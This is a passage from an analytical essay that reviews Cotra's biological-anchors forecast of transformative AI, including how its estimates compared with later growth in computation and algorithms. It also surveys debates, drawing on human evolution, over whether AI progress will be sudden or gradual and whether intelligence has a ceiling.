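| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized network that gets feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
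| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized network that gets feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than evolution did | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the closest to Moravec's. Cotra put the brain at 10^15 FLOP a second, 100 times Moravec's figure, so a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because machines learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of experience. Accounting for what companies could already afford then raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28, because some company would probably have built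 transformative AI if a few times AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP had been enough.

The three network anchors have 65% of the weight between them. They assume a network that performs 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times as much as a brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters (adjustable numbers), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Cotra estimated the cost of training it as

F × H × KP^α,

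where F is the FLOP per second of experience, P is the number of parameters and KP^α is the number of training examples. K and α come from research on how much data existing networks need. With α at about 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many examples.

H, the horizon, is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the network did well. It is very short for a network that predicts the next word, but might be months or years for one that is learning how to master new professions. The three anchors differ in H, which makes the long-horizon estimate ten million times the short-horizon one. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty. Biology has some bearing on it, since it took evolution a generation to test how well a brain worked, but it is mostly a question about how machines learn.

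The genome anchor is based on the assumption that engineers could do what evolution did, by searching through compact recipes for brains instead of brains themselves. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, which is very few parameters for a network that computes as much as a brain. Cotra tested the idea with mice, whose genome is about as large as a human's. By the same reasoning, training a system to learn new video games as well as a person should have cost only about $2.25 million. Researchers had tried to build such systems and failed, so Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

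To estimate evolution's computation, Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP a second. If 10^21 of them were alive at a time, they performed 10^25 FLOP a second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. The blogger Scott Alexander's review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives 10^45, but Cotra's stated total is 10^41, which matches her inputs. Shulman and Bostrom's corrected low end is nearly the same, about 3 × 10^41, because 10^25 neurons at one operation a second also perform 10^25 operations a second.

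Cotra thought that training would probably take less computation than evolution did. If evolution performed 10^25 FLOP a second, AlphaStar's whole training run used about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could play a complicated strategy game.

Cotra then estimated how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would bring these amounts within reach. According to Alexander's earlier summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

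### Whether a brain's consumption can date anything

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is mistaken. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have and how much they would need to build it, given what they know about building minds. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power from a graph, but they know almost nothing about how much is needed. A brain shows how much computation one design uses, and a better design might need far less.

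Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect that better designs than the brain exist. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many steps at once. A fast chip can imitate 1,000 simultaneous steps by doing them in turn, but 1,000 slow processors can't always divide up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. Brains also use about half a million times as much energy as the theoretical minimum for the computation they do. The energy point is weaker support, because a brain could waste energy on every operation without performing any unnecessary ones.

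Bird muscle was a reasonable yardstick for aircraft engines because anything that stays up by pushing air downwards must use power to do so. Nobody has found a comparable law that sets a useful minimum for the computation a mind needs.

Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defends a more modest use of the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argues that once people can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, someone will probably build it, either that way or by a cheaper route. An algorithm nobody has thought of could therefore only bring the date forward. On this reading, Yudkowsky's point about better designs is a reason to expect AI sooner than the anchors suggest, as Yudkowsky already did.

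Yudkowsky answers that brute force gives an upper bound only if it works. He suspected that GPT-3's design, even scaled to the size of a human brain, would plateau not far above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong candidate for transformative AI. Models descended from it have since gone far beyond GPT-3, helped by new training methods, so Karnofsky was closer to the truth on this point.

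The bound is still soft. The evolution anchor counts only the computation done in brains, and Cotra left a 10% chance that even this much would not be enough. Cotra also treated the resulting probabilities as a rough central estimate of the date. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, a central estimate of 2052 will have been about 20 years too late, even though 2052 will have been correct as an upper bound.

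### How the forecast turned out

By February 2026, when Alexander reviewed the forecast, most people who followed the subject no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible. In 2022, Cotra had already moved the median to 2040. Alexander traces most of the error to "effective computation", which is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The forecast implied that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

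Alexander describes the distance to transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so that means reaching 10^35, close to the medium-horizon anchor. At 3.6-fold a year, the wait is 12/log(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold, it is about 12. The same calculation for each anchor gives these waits from 2020:

| Anchor | Wait at 3.6-fold a year | Wait at 10.7-fold a year |
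|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9 years | 5 years |
| Short-horizon network | 14 years | 8 years |
| Genome | 19 years | 10 years |
| Medium-horizon network | 21 years | 11 years |
| Long-horizon network | 27 years | 15 years |
| Evolution | 32 years | 17 years |

These sums are simpler than Cotra's model, in which growth eventually levels off. That is one reason the model's median was 2052 and not the early 2040s. In a fuller recalculation, the forecaster John Crox put measured growth rates into an updated version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research. The result was 2030, similar to the answer in the faster column.

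Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected each FLOP to become about 1.3 times as useful every year, but it became about three times as useful. Computation grew about 3.6-fold a year rather than the expected 2.8-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would have cut the 22-year wait to 13 years.

Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a network called AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. At that rate, each FLOP would become about 1.7 times as useful every year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly tune their algorithms for a system that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that progress can look ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

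Cotra had warned that this part of the model had taken the least time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also noted that most of the work had gone into the anchors and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending, and it disputed the estimates for those three. A blogger called Nostalgebraist singled out the reliance on one paper about image classifiers, mainly as a side point in an argument about chip prices.

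Even threefold may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, which would cut the wait for twelve orders of magnitude to about nine years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. But this estimate measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls, and the compute needed to reach a new level of capability for the first time may not fall as fast.

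### Comparing the anchors with today's models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since released training figures of a kind that companies usually keep private. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. In raw terms, 100 human brains compute 10^26 FLOP by the age of 32. That total is a hundredth of Cotra's lifetime anchor and a hundred-thousandth of the short-horizon one.

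Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, so those ratios don't compare like with like and make the anchors look far too high. If algorithms have improved threefold a year for six years, 10^26 FLOP now is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020. At sixfold a year, it is equivalent to about 5 × 10^30. At either rate, a model at Kaplan's limit would exceed the lifetime anchor but fall short of the short-horizon one.

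Some models may have used more computation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Claude Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP. Kaplan thinks public estimates for Claude models are typically too high, but "most" allows for exceptions. A model with ten times as much computation would already be past the short-horizon anchor, assuming sixfold yearly progress.

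Today's models are not transformative in Cotra's sense, because the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. So the lifetime anchor's median was probably too low, as Cotra suspected in giving it a weight of only 5%. It is too early to judge the higher anchors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who now works at the evaluation group METR, as writing in November 2026 that AI appeared to have crossed Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. If that acceleration leads to transformative AI soon, the long-horizon and evolution anchors will have been much too high.

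Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already been ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people seconds or hours and have not transformed the economy. But Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs to get feedback during training, not how long a task takes. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word could still work for a day on a piece of software. Cotra allowed for this, and noted that several researchers considered it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the compute used in training.

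### How much of the error was biological

The mistake Alexander identifies is about how quickly engineers improve their algorithms, so even a perfect knowledge of brains would not have corrected it. Kaplan's account supports this, since he holds that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do.

Some of these gains don't show up in text-prediction training, the part of training that the short-horizon anchor most resembles. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that predict text equally well. On an index of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The difference came from later training by trial and error, which teaches a model to solve problems and use tools. Yudkowsky had this kind of change in mind when he said that the computation AI needs depends on what people know, though Alexander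 reasonably regards it as too small to be the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected.

It doesn't follow that the biological part was right. The choice of horizon matters, because the short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. That is nearly 13 years at the slower growth rate, more than the ten years the faster rate took off the forecast. Alexander suggests that the choice hardly matters over twelve orders of magnitude, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. They partly do in Cotra's average, but that depends on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement. Alexander concedes that the average may have come out well by luck.

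Even the arrival of transformative AI would be weak evidence for any one anchor. At 10.7-fold growth, effective computation passes one of Cotra's medians at least once every four years between 2025 and 2037. Transformative AI in 2030 would fit the genome anchor almost exactly, but that would not show that training an AI is related to the number of bytes in human DNA.

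## What human evolution suggests about the speed and ceiling of progress

Forecasters use biological anchors to estimate when machines will match people. Writers on AI have also used human evolution to predict how quickly machines will improve around that point and whether they will go far beyond it.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good noted that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did all such work better than any person could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Whether it happens depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the first round of redesign makes a system 10% better. If every later round improves it by another 10%, the system passes 1,000 times its starting level after 73 rounds. If each percentage gain is only 90% as large as the one before, the system never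 gets past about 2.7 times its starting level. Nobody has watched an intelligent system redesign itself over many rounds, so people have looked for evidence in human evolution.

### Three to four times the brain

A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has about 86 billion neurons, compared with roughly 28 billion. The two lineages separated only about six million years ago, yet humans have landed on the Moon while chimpanzees use simple tools. Size alone can't explain this difference, because a chimpanzee has about four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey without a comparable gap in achievement.

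In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) attributes most of the difference to better "algorithms", meaning how a brain processes information. He argues that human ancestry shows no sign of diminishing returns to such improvements.

Part of the argument concerns the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere, such as to the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

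The argument also draws on how mutations spread. A mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it does, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. With a population of 10,000 and an advantage of 1%, the chance is 2% and the spread takes about 1,800 generations. With an advantage of 0.1%, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 18,000 generations, or some 460,000 years. If later improvements to the brain had been worth much less than earlier ones, evolution would have nearly stalled. But Yudkowsky puts the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans at only 1.8 million.

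Those intervals are informative only if we know how much intelligence improved in each, which Yudkowsky estimates from rough indicators such as tools, campfires and skull sizes. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger, so progress could have stayed steady even if each unit of selection produced less improvement. And natural selection favors reproductive success, so a slightly cleverer animal may gain a lot if it competes for mates with others that are nearly as clever. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a machine trying to solve a scientific problem would not have this advantage.

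The record of human evolution is fair evidence that brains did not become drastically harder to improve between apes and humans. It is much weaker evidence about improvements beyond the human level, because none of our ancestors exceeded that level.

### What evolution was selecting for

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered another explanation for the sudden rise of humans. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Robin Hanson's successor as the leading defender of gradual progress. Richard Ngo, who quotes the argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, calls this explanation the changing selection pressures argument.

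Christiano points out that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced well, not ones that could do science. Selection also doesn't favour traits because they would help distant descendants, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge on, even if the group gains a lot. Some simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology or culture long before selection favoured those changes. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so they should find such changes as they become available, and the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly.

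A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* compares this to a physics student who one day needs abstract algebra and learns it quickly. The student's algebra scores would jump suddenly while their physics scores rose steadily, because the student had been working on physics.

Ngo doubts that developers will be so thorough, and gave only a 30% probability to people continually pursuing every simple but powerful change. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Developers may also be unable to train for the ability they want, and so train for something easier to measure and hope the rest follows.

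Language models partly support Ngo's argument. Their developers trained them to predict text, and they gained many other skills in the process. But developers also tested each new model for those skills and began to train for them directly, as Christiano's argument implies they would.

The disagreement is more about sudden leaps than about speed. Ngo notes that even the gradual progress Christiano expects is much faster than most people expect. If Christiano is right, the rise of humans is poor evidence that AI will leap ahead, but it isn't evidence that progress will be slow.

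### How much of the gap is culture

Reaching the Moon took the combined knowledge of many people. Humans can build on what others have learned because they can speak and write, and because there are far more of them than there are chimpanzees. Yudkowsky recognises that the more of the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements one attributes to this, the less one can attribute to better brains.

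A small improvement in copying may have made a large difference. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts about ten rounds of copying on average. At 95% it lasts about 20, and at 99% about 100. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland as support. The commenters reasonably object that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Each skill might suddenly become teachable at a different time, so the total number of teachable skills could still rise smoothly.

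*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that culture makes human evolution a very bad guide to AI. For most of evolution, each animal learned from scratch, and nearly everything it learned was lost when it died. Once each generation could build on the last, a sharp jump in human capabilities was bound to follow. Developers don't train AI systems by repeatedly discarding everything they have learned, so AI will not go through that particular jump. Language models have also learned from centuries of human writing, so they already have much of the benefit of accumulated culture.

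Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, so culture could not have produced human achievements without better brains. He adds that people may have realised only a small part of what sharing knowledge makes possible. Speech is slow and every child has to start again, whereas a machine could copy a learned skill thousands of times. In one online game, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together, which suggests that human brains combine inefficiently. But Yudkowsky allows that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little may have been worth more than any later improvement. Brains and culture developed together, so we can't tell from the human record how much each would have achieved alone.

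### Chollet's opposite conclusion

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued from the same cases in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Chollet wrote that every intelligent system we know of is specialised, so a human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, which is why even people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for thousands of years, but bottlenecks keep appearing, and Chollet held that the resulting progress has been roughly linear.

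In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. That average includes countless worlds without patterns, in which a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is no more likely to land heads than tails on the next flip. Our world has patterns, and a mind that can find more kinds of them will succeed in more places.

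Humans are specialised in some ways, but much less than other animals. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the examples of a falcon, which dives at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale, which dives miles into the sea. People have built machines that take them faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale, though evolution did not prepare them for either.

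The limited power of geniuses is also weak evidence about the ceiling on intelligence, because all humans have nearly the same brain design. Suppose a new ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for selection to favour the genes for that ability. Complex new abilities therefore have to spread through a species piece by piece, and nobody is born with a radically better brain. Someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would not have predicted what humans can do.

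No known intelligence has improved itself explosively, but no animal could redesign its own brain, so we would have seen no explosion whether or not such redesign leads to one. Chollet's evidence from science is more relevant, because scientists do use their discoveries to make further discoveries. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes the claim that self-improving systems manage only linear progress, though growth of a few percent a year is far from explosive. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear and blames bureaucracy, but offers no evidence for that explanation.

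### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a more careful case for slow progress. Thorstad grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the claim that they will then improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even exponential growth may not be enough for that, since a thousandfold increase takes nearly 350 years at 2% a year. Rapid growth also tends to end. In 1960 a well-known model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

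Thorstad expects improvement to slow partly because researchers find the easy ideas first. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers made nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times faster.

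Computer chips show that progress can continue even as research gets harder. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell 18-fold, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad considers such increases unsustainable. If machines could do the research, though, each improvement would also add to the research effort, and the outcome would depend on whether the effort grew faster than the problems got harder.

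Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in performance, including in chess and Go ratings. That result depends on how performance is measured. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means a player's expected score is ten times the opponent's, and a lead of 800 points means it is 100 times. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the ratio of expected scores. It is unclear why the rating would measure intelligence if the ratio doesn't.

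Thorstad's criticism of David Chalmers's argument is more convincing. Chalmers inferred from Alan Turing's success in designing computers that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people can design. Thorstad answers that we can't infer from one favourable point early in a field's history that returns will stay high. Human evolution covers a longer period than Turing's career, but using it to predict progress far beyond humans has the same problem.

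### Limits on brains and limits on machines

Even if returns stay high for a while, intelligence might have a ceiling not far above the best human minds. Human brains certainly have limits, but many of these come from having a body:

| Limit | Why it constrains brains | How machines differ |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | The body has to find food for the brain | A data centre can use the output of a power station |
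| Birth | A baby's head has to pass through the birth canal | Engineers can add hardware in another building |
| Signal speed | A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second | Chips perform billions of steps a second |
| Lifespan | Most of what a person has learned is lost at death | Engineers can save and copy a trained system |

A long life matters because the benefits of a large brain take years to make up for the resources needed to develop it. Econlib describes the economist Arthur Robson's argument that if early humans had died as young as chimpanzees do, their parents could never have recovered the resources they put into raising them. A machine also costs a lot to train, but its owners can run many copies as soon as training ends.

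None of these limits applies to intelligence in general under Mariscal's scope rule, because each depends on facts about animal bodies. They may not even be what stopped human brains from growing. Yudkowsky notes that some people have unusually large heads and were born without endangering their mothers, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Escaping a limit doesn't guarantee more intelligence either, since elephants have more neurons than humans (257 billion) but aren't more intelligent.

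Other limits apply to anything made of matter. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. If a computer takes a billion steps a second, parts more than 30 centimetres apart can't exchange a message within a single step. A larger machine must wait for signals from its distant parts or let them work more independently. Computation also gives off heat. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and Yudkowsky accepts that limited matter and usable energy must eventually end any exponential growth. These constraints could still leave room for machines far more capable than people.

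Some people suspect a different kind of ceiling, in which a mind that reaches the human level can think anything thinkable, just as a computer that can run any program can simulate any other computer. Yudkowsky replies that an immortal person who didn't understand linear algebra could follow written rules, step by step, to simulate someone who did. The simulated mathematician would understand linear algebra even though the person following the rules still did not.

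Chess refutes the claim that no mind could surpass the best humans at any task. The program Deep Rybka 3 played far better than Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations a second, less than a millionth of Yudkowsky's rough estimate for a brain. Evolution never selected brains for chess, so they can effectively use only a little of their computing power to play it.

Yudkowsky also points to the board game Go. In 2017 a program called AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any person. More recently, AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. Those results are weaker evidence about the human maximum, because people might have solved the problems eventually.

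### What recent measurements add

Recent estimates that AI algorithms have been improving at least threefold a year suggest that researchers have not run out of good ideas. They don't show that good ideas are as easy to find as before, because AI companies have also put more money and computing power into the search.

Test scores are even harder to interpret. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on the index of general capability that Kaplan used, but that gap doesn't measure how much more intelligent o1 was. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless intelligent systems can be ranked on a single scale. Even with such a ranking, equal steps on an index might not be equal gains in intelligence, so a straight line on a graph of scores could represent steady, accelerating or slowing progress.

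Evidence about AI's contribution to AI research is more directly relevant. If Cotra was right in November 2026 that AI appeared to have crossed Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of this research, AI is already helping to improve AI. If AI doubled the speed of research, the next model would arrive in half the time. But progress would keep accelerating, as an explosion requires, only if that model sped up research again by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems.

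Faster thinking may also speed up research by a much smaller factor. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast, partly because they would have to run smaller experiments.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of self-improvement. To detect a self-reinforcing process, we would need to know how much each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next, with the same people and computers. AI companies have increased their spending and computing power while giving more of the research to AI, so we can't separate their effects using the overall trend. If progress stays steady while AI does more of the work, ideas may be getting harder to find about as fast as the extra help arrives.
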